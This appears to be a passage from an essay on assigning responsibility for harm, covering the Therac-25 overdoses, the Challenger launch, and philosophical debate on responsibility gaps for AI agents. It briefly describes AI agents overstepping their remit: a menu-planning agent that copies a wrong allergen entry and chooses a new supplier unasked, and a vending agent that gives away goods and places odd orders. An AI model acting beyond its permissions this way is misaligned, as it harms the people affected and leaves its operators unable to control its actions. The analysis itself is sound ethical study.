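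AECL's managers had more information than anyone else, since word of every injury eventually reached the company. They had the authority to warn all the hospitals or withdraw the machine. They could have learned more by investigating when Tim Still, the physicist at Kennestone, first telephoned. Still told Rose that after he shared his suspicions with colleagues, AECL called to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. AECL defended its response in a statement to Rose, saying it had reacted quickly to accidents "during the 1986 to 1988 time-frame", but three of the six overdoses happened before 1986.

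Canada's radiation regulator knew about the Hamilton overdose and responded well at first. One of its physicists analysed the machine, and in November 1985 the regulator asked AECL for several changes. It wanted the machine to require a complete reset after a dose-rate malfunction, instead of letting the operator continue by pressing "P". AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press it from five to three. The regulator also asked for a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. AECL had met neither request when the first Tyler patient came in four months later. The reset rule would have spared him the second exposure, though not the first, if it had covered Malfunction 54.

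The FDA knew less. It heard about a problem at Hamilton, but nobody told it about the Kennestone injury until after the Tyler overdoses, which it first heard about from the Texas health department. Hospitals had no legal duty to report injuries at the time. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and repeatedly sent back AECL's plans for fixing it because they were too vague. Leveson and Turner call this response impressive for an agency with little experience of software in medical devices. But hospitals kept using the machine while the FDA and AECL exchanged letters, and in January 1987 it injured the second Yakima patient.

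A different software error caused that overdose. The program added one to a counter each time it ran through its set-up routine, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter's maximum was 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. If an operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable out of place. According to an AECL manager, changes the company had planned after Tyler but not yet installed would have prevented the injury. The two regulators did not have AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use until February 1987. They had reason to hesitate, because shutting down the machines meant denying patients treatment, as a Canadian official pointed out to Rose.

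The hospitals knew about their own patients' burns but had little way to find the cause. They could have changed some things without AECL's help. With a working intercom or video monitor at Tyler, the operator could have noticed the patient's distress before she pressed "P". Kennestone had disabled the printout that would have recorded the treatment. The Hamilton clinic, by contrast, hired a consultant, who recommended the independent turntable check in September 1985. A Toronto hospital fitted its own dose monitor before treating anyone with the machine, but unlike the staff at Tyler, it already knew about the accidents.

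The Tyler operator caused the harm in the same sense that the canteen assistant caused the pupil's illness, but she is not to blame for it. She knew that the machine often stopped and that this had never hurt anyone. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator had been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. The manual did not explain the error codes, and AECL had expected only its own developers to see such messages, according to Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*. She could have checked on the patient before she pressed "P", but nothing on her screen gave her a reason to.

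### How the operator's memory exposed the fault

After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but never saw Malfunction 54. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator was preparing a man for treatment on his face. She made the same mistake, corrected it the same way, and saw the same message. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and then the patient moaning. She went straight to Hager.

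Hager took the machine out of service and tried to reproduce the fault with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. By Rose's account it was a Friday, and they stayed for hours after everyone else had gone home, typing the prescription again and again. Eventually they got the message to appear and worked out that it depended on how fast they made the correction. This explains why the engineers had missed it. Someone testing a machine carefully is likely to type slowly, but the operator was quick because she had entered so many prescriptions. Hager needed practice before he could produce the error at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day to report that he couldn't reproduce it, Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine.

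After the first overdose, the hospital could easily have blamed the operator, who had mistyped the mode and pressed "P" after a warning. If it had suspended her, a slower typist might have taken over and the second patient might have lived. But everyone would then have concluded that the operator was the problem, and the error would have stayed in the machine for the next fast typist at any hospital. If the hospital had kept her on but threatened her with dismissal or a lawsuit, she would have had good reason to say as little as possible about her keystrokes. Her memory was the main evidence of what she had typed, because the machine kept no usable record.

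Somebody else might have found the error eventually. Borger's students had been triggering it for years, but he looked for the cause only after he heard about Tyler, and even with that clue he needed two months to find it. AECL had also found and supposedly fixed problems with the same cursor key twice in 1985, although no one can tell whether those problems were related to the overdoses.

### Nissenbaum's verdict

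In *Computing and Accountability* (1994, reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics*, 2007), Helen Nissenbaum uses the Therac-25 to illustrate the problem of many hands, the first of her four barriers to accountability. She looks for people who both contributed to the harm and were at fault. The operators were the most direct human cause, but she does not think this makes them accountable. She faults AECL for its software engineering, testing, safety analysis and slow response to reports. She also finds two hospitals negligent, one for monitors that did not work and the other for poor treatment records.

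Nissenbaum concludes that it was hard to say who should have stepped forward, because no individual was both an obvious cause of the overdoses and a decision maker. People at the bottom could say they were following orders, and people at the top could say they were far removed from the injuries. But she warns that this difficulty does not mean nobody was to blame. She criticises Leveson and Turner for writing that they did not wish to criticise the manufacturer "or anyone else", because she considers their findings an excellent starting point for deciding who was accountable.

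Leveson and Turner show restraint because they want to prevent future accidents. They argue that calling an accident "human error" is not very helpful, because nearly everything that contributes to an accident is somebody's error. This is a good argument against ending the inquiry with the operator, but a much weaker one against asking AECL's managers why they told Tyler that there had been no other cases.

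The evidence supports Nissenbaum's verdict on AECL as a company, but it doesn't show which individuals were to blame, partly because nobody with the power to find out completed an inquiry. *Medical Devices* notes that there was no official investigation. The Kennestone patient's lawyer told Rose that AECL settled once he gave notice that he would question its staff under oath. The settlement compensated the patient, but it also meant that the staff did not have to answer the lawyer's questions.

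So the case may not be a problem of many hands in van de Poel's strict sense, because somebody at AECL, like the caterer's operations manager, may well have had both the warnings and the authority to act on them. Outsiders can't tell who. There was only one programmer, and it was still unclear who should answer for the deaths, so the number of programmers had little to do with the difficulty of assigning responsibility.

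### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

AECL trusted its software because it had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. *Medical Devices* describes this as confusing reliability with safety. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before the first overdose there. A company can easily make the same mistake with an AI agent that has completed thousands of orders without trouble, since a long run of successes is little evidence of how bad a rare failure will be.

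Reports about an AI agent can also remain scattered, as the hospitals' reports did. If ten caterers use the same menu-planning agent and each sees one strange allergen entry, each may dismiss it as bad luck, while the product maker could see all ten. The Therac-25's users eventually solved this problem themselves by forming a group. In March 1987 they met with AECL and the regulators, and according to a Canadian official, the parties agreed in a single day on what had to change.

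The comparison with AI agents is weaker when it comes to finding the fault. The Therac-25 ran a fixed program, so the right keystrokes at the right speed produced the same error in Texas and at AECL. Even when engineers could not reproduce the 1987 overdose at Yakima, they could read the code and find the counter that rolled over to zero. With machine learning, as Cooper and colleagues note, outputs can vary from one run to the next. Their 2022 paper predates current agents, but the point still applies. An agent may act differently when given the same instruction again, and its mistake may not correspond to any one line of code.

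Even an operator who remembered her instruction perfectly might therefore be unable to help an investigator the way the Tyler operator helped Hager. The investigator would need a record of what the agent read and did at the time. In 1987, the hospitals asked AECL for a similar record of the Therac-25's operation, and AECL replied that the machine did not have enough memory to keep one. Most companies that deploy AI agents today have enough storage to keep such a record.

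## How the Challenger launch was approved against engineers' advice

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because the cold might affect those seals. These engineers were in the same room as managers who could have delayed the launch, whereas the Therac-25 warnings were scattered among hospitals that did not know about one another. Even so, the engineers' warning did not reach the top of NASA's approval chain.

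President Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reproduces enough testimony for readers to follow who heard what, and when.

### Why the cold mattered

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, which Thiokol made in Utah and shipped to Florida. Two thin rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside at each "field joint", where two segments met. The primary ring had to seal the joint, and the secondary ring was a backup.

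At ignition, the pressure pushed the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts. The same pressure bent those parts slightly apart, so the gap widened within a fraction of a second and the rubber had to spring outwards to keep it closed. Cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing the gap with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

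Thiokol had measured this effect in early 1985 by squeezing an O-ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart, roughly as the joint would open. At 100°F (38°C), the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C), it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C), it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A real joint had far less time to seal. Thiokol estimated that the secondary ring would seal in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition but had only a slight chance of sealing after 330.

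### Four years of damaged seals

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. But after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, conceded that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so senior officials waived the rule. Many managers at Marshall and Thiokol still relied on the secondary ring.

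When more erosion appeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and soot got past the primary rings in two field joints. Thiokol told Marshall in an 18-page briefing that the cold had made this more likely. The one-page version for NASA's top-level review did not mention temperature.

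The worst damage came in April 1985 in a different joint, at the nozzle. A primary ring there never sealed, and gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, then began to erode the secondary ring. In July, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives. Lund set up a team to solve the problem, but by October its members were complaining that the company gave them too little help, and one of them, Robert Ebeling, began his report with the word "HELP!"

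Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded to the nozzle damage with a "launch constraint", which meant that the shuttle could not fly until somebody had either solved the problem or justified flying without a solution. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint only obliged managers to check, at each review, that the latest damage was within their experience. He had also applied the constraint only to the nozzle joint and not to the field joints, one of which failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out to him that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar one for the field joint was suspect too.

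NASA's senior managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the Commission found no mention of either in any flight-review briefing. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to mark the O-ring problem as closed, though Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy said the closure was a mistake, but because of it the constraint never came up in Challenger's review.

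### The evening of 27 January

Ebeling heard at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time that forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. He called his colleagues together and telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, who arranged a conference call with NASA. McDonald insisted that the engineers, not the programme managers, should decide on a safe temperature.

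On a preliminary call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy manager for the shuttle, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay. He urged his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to warn Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions. He later confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to take the matter higher was his.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers had faxed their charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly described the soot from the cold launch a year earlier. Somebody objected that a flight at 75°F had also produced soot. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had produced much more, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

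Mulloy asked for the view of Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for the boosters, and Kilminster backed the engineers. Mulloy argued that the data did not support them. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy complained at some point that with such a limit NASA might not be able to launch until April.

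The objection about the warm flight was weaker than it sounded, because people on the call compared only the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place at a wide range of temperatures, and left out the flights without damage. By the Commission's count, all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three out of twenty at 66°F or above. Thiokol and NASA had all these figures, but nobody had put them on one chart.

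At about 10:30 p.m., Kilminster asked for five minutes so that Thiokol's staff could talk privately, but they kept the line muted for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, began by saying they had to make a management decision. Another engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for the managers on a pad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they realised they were not persuading the managers. Mason testified that somebody also mentioned a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody had polled the engineers.

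Lund later explained that he had changed his mind because Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night Thiokol had to prove that they were not, and it couldn't. He admitted that he should have noticed the switch. There was so little data about cold launches that neither side could have proved its case, so it mattered a great deal which side had the burden of proof.

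Kilminster went back on the line at about 11 p.m. and read the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed it and faxed it at 11:45. McDonald, who was with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida and had not heard the private discussion, kept arguing for a delay. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told NASA to fly outside the motor's tested limits. They told him the decision was not his concern.

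Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning. The air had warmed to 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), but the Commission lists the joint temperature as 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

### Where the objection stopped

NASA approved each launch at four levels, starting with the contractors at Level IV and ending with the head of space flight at Level I.

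| Who | Place in the launch decision | What they knew of Thiokol's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's managers | Level IV | All of it |
| Mulloy and Reinartz, at Marshall | Level III | The first recommendation and the reversal, but not the private discussion |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Outside the chain | That some people at Thiokol had opposed a cold launch, and that the matter was settled |
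| Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | Level II | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore, head of space flight | Level I | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Ran the launch at Kennedy | Nothing |

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at around 11:30 that night about the booster recovery ships and ice on the launch pad, but they did not tell him about the O-ring question. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the question concerned only the boosters, that managers at his level had resolved it, and that NASA had no written temperature limit for the joints. Thomas said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. He said this in hindsight, but Hardy had said during the earlier teleconference that he would not overrule Thiokol, so an open disagreement could well have delayed the flight.

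In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave officials at NASA headquarters a detailed briefing on the O-ring erosion. The Commission thought the briefing should have led to repairs before the next flight, but the briefing also advised that it was safe to continue flying. Headquarters never heard that the people closest to the problem had withdrawn that assurance for cold weather.

Kilminster's signature showed that Thiokol recommended the launch and identified someone who could be asked to justify the recommendation. It did not show whether his engineers agreed, or that the company had recommended against launching two hours earlier. It also discouraged further questions. Lucas testified that he did not pass the concern on to Moore or Aldrich because he had seen the signed fax. Earlier in January, Kilminster and Mulloy had signed certificates of readiness that did not mention O-ring problems,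 and neither did anything else in the several inches of paper from Challenger's reviews. The dietitian's approval of the allergen sheet likewise recorded her agreement but not what her screen had left out.

NASA might have learned more by asking Thiokol to list everyone who disagreed and their reasons. Reinartz did ask for objections, but from a group whose bosses had just announced the company's position.

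### A flawed process or a normal one

The Commission concluded that the decision was flawed because the people who made it lacked essential facts. It criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. It also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". On this account, the managers at Thiokol and Marshall bear the most responsibility, since they knew of the objection and either overruled it or did not report it. Aldrich and Moore can say they did not know, at least about the objection raised that night.

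The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct too, but changed her mind after reading NASA's records in the National Archives. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarises her explanation, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. Each time a flight came back with damaged seals, engineers and managers first treated the damage as a new danger. They then analysed it, found a local cause, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. That amount of damage became the standard for judging the next case. Many flights came back with no damage, which reassured them, and schedule pressure discouraged a long pause for tests. Outsiders could not easily correct the group, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and senior officials relied on each group's summary of its own parts.

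Vaughan describes the disaster as a mistake rather than misconduct, and says that nobody broke NASA's rules in approving the boosters. The Rogers Commission had found that Marshall broke at least one rule, which required managers to report launch constraints to Level II. Vaughan replies in general terms that the actions the Commission considered violations followed NASA's written procedures.

Blame depends more on whether the managers should have recognised the danger than on this dispute, because a manager can follow every procedure and still be careless with other people's lives. Vaughan gives them a partial excuse, since others had also got used to the damage. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, and Thiokol's own staff asked to close the O-ring problem. Vaughan writes that all but one of the company's engineers left the call expecting more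 damage to the seals, but not a catastrophe.

Normalisation is a better excuse for the years before the launch than for the night before it. By then, specialists had told the managers directly that this flight was outside all their experience. Normalisation may explain why Mulloy found that warning hard to accept, but not why he didn't mention it to Aldrich when they were already on the telephone.

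Vaughan thinks punishment is appropriate when people's actions cause such harm, but that it doesn't prevent much by itself because the next person in the job will face the same pressures. She traces some of those pressures to Congress and to NASA's leaders, who had promised that the shuttle would fly often and largely pay for itself. The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 supports her view. Foam broke off its fuel tank and damaged a wing, and seven more astronauts died. Columbia Magazine notes that the investigators' findings echoed those about Challenger.

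### What Lund owed as an engineer

Michael Davis, who rejects many hands as an excuse, has written several times about Lund. In *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) say that it is only fair to judge him by what he knew that night. They argue that Mason's remark about hats can't simply have meant that Lund should ignore his technical knowledge, because Mason was an engineer himself and had just gone through the evidence. For Davis, engineers differ from managers in what they have committed themselves to. A profession is a group of people who agree to serve an ideal together, and their code of ethics sets out the terms. Modern engineering codes put the safety of the public first. Lund therefore owed NASA and the astronauts an engineer's judgement, and should have withheld his approval unless he thought the launch was safe.

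Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook that reprints Davis's account of the case, similarly concludes that Lund let the company's needs control his judgement and put its interests above the astronauts' safety.

Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch, still defended managers' right to listen to their engineers and then decide for themselves. Davis can accept this, since Mason could have overruled the engineers in his own name and told NASA he was doing so. But NASA relied on Thiokol's technical judgement, and when the vice-president for engineering changed sides, the recommendation looked like an engineering conclusion when it was not.

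Vaughan's research raises a harder problem for Davis, because thinking like an engineer at NASA meant trusting numbers over intuition, and Boisjoly had no numbers for a launch at that temperature. By that standard, the managers who dismissed his worry were thinking like engineers too. A code that puts safety first does help, because it tells an engineer what to do when there isn't enough data. But it would not have protected Lund from his employer. Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge that engineering societies rarely enforced their codes, and that most American engineers had no licence to lose.

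### Who bore the consequences

According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald alerted the Commission to the conference call, which NASA and Thiokol had not disclosed voluntarily. Thiokol demoted him after he testified, and gave him a leading role in redesigning the joint only after members of Congress threatened the company's contracts.

Boisjoly fared worse. Thiokol's representatives told Congress they were proud of the employees who had testified, including him, but his managers cut him off from the redesign work and some colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave within months and never returned to the company. He sued Thiokol unsuccessfully and later lectured to engineers about ethics. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for his conduct.

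Mulloy, Lucas and Mason all retired in 1986, and prosecutors charged nobody. Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees without accepting legal liability, and kept the booster contract. Ebeling, who had started the effort to stop the launch, also retired soon afterwards. Thirty years later he told an interviewer that he still blamed himself for not arguing well enough.

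## What changes when one of the contributors is an AI agent

At AECL and at Thiokol, people made every decision that led to a death, but an AI agent makes some decisions itself. For example, nobody told the menu-planning agent to copy the old allergen entry. Philosophers were arguing about whether anyone is responsible for choices like this long before companies used such agents.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from ordinary machines. An operating manual specifies what a machine will do, and in this way the maker hands control to the user. If a candle burns normally and its owner sets his house on fire with it, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because exploding is not something users expect of candles. Matthias thought that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

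1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine lacks this control, because the machine changes its behaviour in use and the maker cannot predict how.
3. The user lacks it too, because the machine often has more information than the user or acts too fast to supervise.
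4. Therefore, for a growing class of machine actions, no person is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The engineers may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but they can't predict what the lift will do on a given morning. They can't remove its errors either, because it learns by trying things that may not work. Matthias thought society could not give up such machines and would have to change its moral practices and laws. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

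The second premise needs some revision to fit today's AI agents, which usually run on a model that has finished training. Their makers still can't predict each particular action, because customers put agents into situations that nobody tested. The product maker's engineers could not have known that the agent would copy that entry in that week, but they could have expected it to fill in some fields wrongly. As Thompson argued about officials, expecting mistakes of that kind can be enough for responsibility. Matthias replies that statistics don't help to assign responsibility because they are no guarantee against a particular error. That is hard to accept, since we blame drivers who speed past a school and hit a child, even though they could not have predicted which child it would be.

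The third premise also covers cases where a company could supervise its agent but chooses not to, because Matthias counts supervision as impossible when it would cost too much, as well as when nobody could do it. People can ask a company that saves money this way to justify its choice.

### Responsibility for deciding to use the machine

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case where an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He imagines an engineer who designs, builds and operates a self-driving vehicle alone. She can't predict what it will do once it sets off, and she makes no effort to find or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, and the vehicle's unpredictability doesn't excuse her, since it was a reason to take more care.

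So a gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. Königs doesn't rule out such a gap, but he says people who worry about gaps have yet to describe the cases they have in mind. They would need to find behaviour that is blameless with an autonomous machine but would have been blameworthy with an ordinary one. Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) and denies that technology creates such a gap.

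This reply works well for the operations manager, because deciding to use an agent and choosing what to let it do unsupervised are ordinary human conduct, which can be done well or badly.

The reply is weaker when several parties share the work. Königs sets aside the problem of many hands by having his engineer work alone. If nobody had warned the operations manager, and the product maker and the dietitian had each reasonably relied on the other's checks, it would be hard to say who had been careless. The agent's unpredictability makes this situation more likely, because each party can reasonably assume that catching its odd mistakes is somebody else's job.

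Königs also argues that any responsibility gaps are not very worrying, and he rejects the fear that they would encourage harmful behaviour. In his favour, people could still blame anyone who was careless. But even a careful company can decide to run ten times as many agents. If nobody has to account for the harm that remains after due care, the company has little reason to consider that harm when choosing how many to run.

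### A shortfall in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They say that either the harm is blameless, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. For them, the real problem is that some machines are riskier than is morally acceptable.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this problem a control gap. It arises when the control an agent has over events doesn't match the moral control it should have or imitate. The menu-planning agent, for example, could decide what the allergen sheet said, but nothing ensured that it wrote only what was true. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a "duty of moral control" in response. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two,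 one part about knowledge and the other about control.

Focusing on control lets somebody act before anyone gets hurt. The caterer should have fixed the agent's handling of allergens even if no pupil had ever fallen ill. But focusing on control doesn't settle which company must fix a problem when each controls only part of it, or help parents who want to know why their child is in hospital.

### Too many people to question

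Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that when AI causes harm, the problem is that too many people are responsible. By "responsible" he means answerable, which he thinks people can be without being at fault. On his account, a person is answerable if they caused or helped to cause a type of harm they had an obligation to guard against.

Kiener's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death has nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner: if we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Someone who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver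 can't bring the child back, but he can explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. Under strict liability in law, a defendant can't escape liability by showing that he took care, whereas Kiener's driver can escape blame that way but must still answer for the death.

Kiener then applies this to a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was careless. Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash, and so must any testers, interface designers and regulators who contributed. Adding more people doesn't reduce anyone's answerability, because a person either is answerable or isn't. But people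 who bear more responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and it may be right to ask them first.

Kiener's test requires less than the usual conditions for answerability, which include a reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing. That helps with AI agents, because outsiders often can't tell whether to suspect anyone until somebody explains what happened. But the test is too narrow in one respect. Kiener imagines a version where Dan's settings cause the crash, but Carol's backup system would have malfunctioned and caused it anyway. He says only Dan must answer, because Carol's system did nothing. But anyone trying to prevent the next crash would want to question Carol too.

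Kiener admits that having so many answerable people creates a dilemma. Questioning all of them is impractical, and he thinks picking only some would be arbitrary and unjust. The second claim seems too strong, since he allows for asking some people first. Cooper and colleagues also point out that someone may be designated as accountable because of their ability to explain or their position in the organisation, even if they were not directly responsible. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing someone, unlike being the easiest person to reach. Kiener adds that people can volunteer, which lets others hold them answerable without treating them unfairly.

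There could still be a gap in blame, but Kiener finds it unclear why we would need blame once people reliably answer for harm. He does accept blaming someone whose answers reveal a fault. This fits well with Königs's view, because people's answers can show which of them was careless.

### What agents change in practice

These philosophers mostly discuss machines in general, but AI agents make some of the difficulties worse. Matthias's rule for ordinary machines depends on whether the machine worked as its manual described. No one can write such a manual for an agent, because the customer supplies the goal and the agent chooses the means. The planner asked for menus within budget, and the agent found a new supplier. That might be a malfunction or exactly what the caterer paid for. The caterer can, however, list what the agent may not do without asking, and if there is no such list, the caterer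 can be asked to justify its absence.

An agent that does well in one place may do badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic repeated its vending-machine experiment with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO". The machine did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A developer can therefore truthfully say that its agent passed the tests, and a customer that it relied on those tests, even though they were a poor guide to how the agent would behave for that customer.

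An agent's parts often come from different firms, which together form its supply chain. The menu-planning agent might use one company's model, another's planning software and a third's ingredient database, along with an ordering account whose spending limit the caterer set. A wrong allergen entry could come from any of these, or from two of them interacting.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fit this arrangement well. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it assumes that one can draw a boundary around an AI system when it goes into use, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that each party has a clearly separate role. They think these assumptions may hold for much conventional AI but fail easily for agents. The Act divides duties among model providers, AI system providers and deployers. A firm that only supplies a tool, such as the ingredient database, has no obvious place among them, although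 its data may determine what a pupil eats.

Most of the Act's substantive duties also apply only to "high-risk" systems, which either serve as certain regulated products or their safety components, or are intended for use in eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice. A lunch-planning agent probably isn't one of them. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't adequately address fragmented responsibility. This seems right, because disclosure helps only if somebody has the job of putting the information together.

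### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility within some groups of people and AI agents. They model a group as a network, with an arrow from one member to another if the first can influence the second. Their theorem is about loops that contain both people and AI agents. In one example, a doctor sends updates to a diagnostic model, which feeds a treatment model, which sends its recommendations back to the doctor.

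Each AI agent's score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that the agent does something outside the range its human supervisor would approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The diagnostic model scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, and the treatment model scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The theorem uses the lowest score in the loop, called Λ here.

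Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

- Only members who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- No member's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- At least one share is above some minimum size.
- The shares add up to exactly 1.

They argue that no member of the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because every member's prediction depends on an AI agent that is partly opaque to them. Each share is therefore at most 1 − Λ. If the loop has *n* members, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This is less than 1, and so too little to satisfy the last condition, whenever

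Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

This threshold is called the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three it is about 0.667, so the clinic is far below it. A trading firm in another example scores 0.621, just below the threshold. If its agents became more autonomous and the score rose to 0.70, each of the three members could carry at most 0.30 of the responsibility. Together they could carry at most 0.90, which would leave 0.10 unassigned.

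Tibebu and Shemtaga also checked their results on 3,000 randomly generated networks, and all behaved as predicted. They acknowledge that this shows only that the model is internally consistent, not that real organisations resemble it.

The theorem applies to fewer cases than its name suggests, because it does not apply to one-way chains, however autonomous the agent is. The school-lunch case is a one-way chain, since the allergen sheet goes from the agent to the dietitian to the canteen assistant and nothing comes back. It would become a loop if the agent adapted to the dietitian's corrections as it worked.

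The proof also requires that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome. But in most organisations, a manager outside the loop chose the agents and set their permissions, and different permissions could have led to a different outcome. Königs would question someone like her first. If she can affect the outcome, she can bear some of the responsibility, and the proof no longer works.

The limit on each share is even harder to defend. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun fires and the stranger dies. The chance of this was one in six, so the limit allows him at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody else can take the rest. The conditions therefore conflict even with one person, no loop and no AI. This also undermines the claim that one-way systems always allow an acceptable division.

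People can sometimes predict an outcome even when they can't predict the agent's actions. A trader may have no idea which trades an agent will make, yet be almost certain that the agent will lose money with its current settings. The probability of a loss is then high however autonomous the agent is, and the trader's share of responsibility can be large.

Finally, requiring shares to add up to 1 treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, an idea both Davis and Kiener reject. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the requirement partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. But the shares then add up to more than 1, so this is evidence against the requirement. Tibebu and Shemtaga also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

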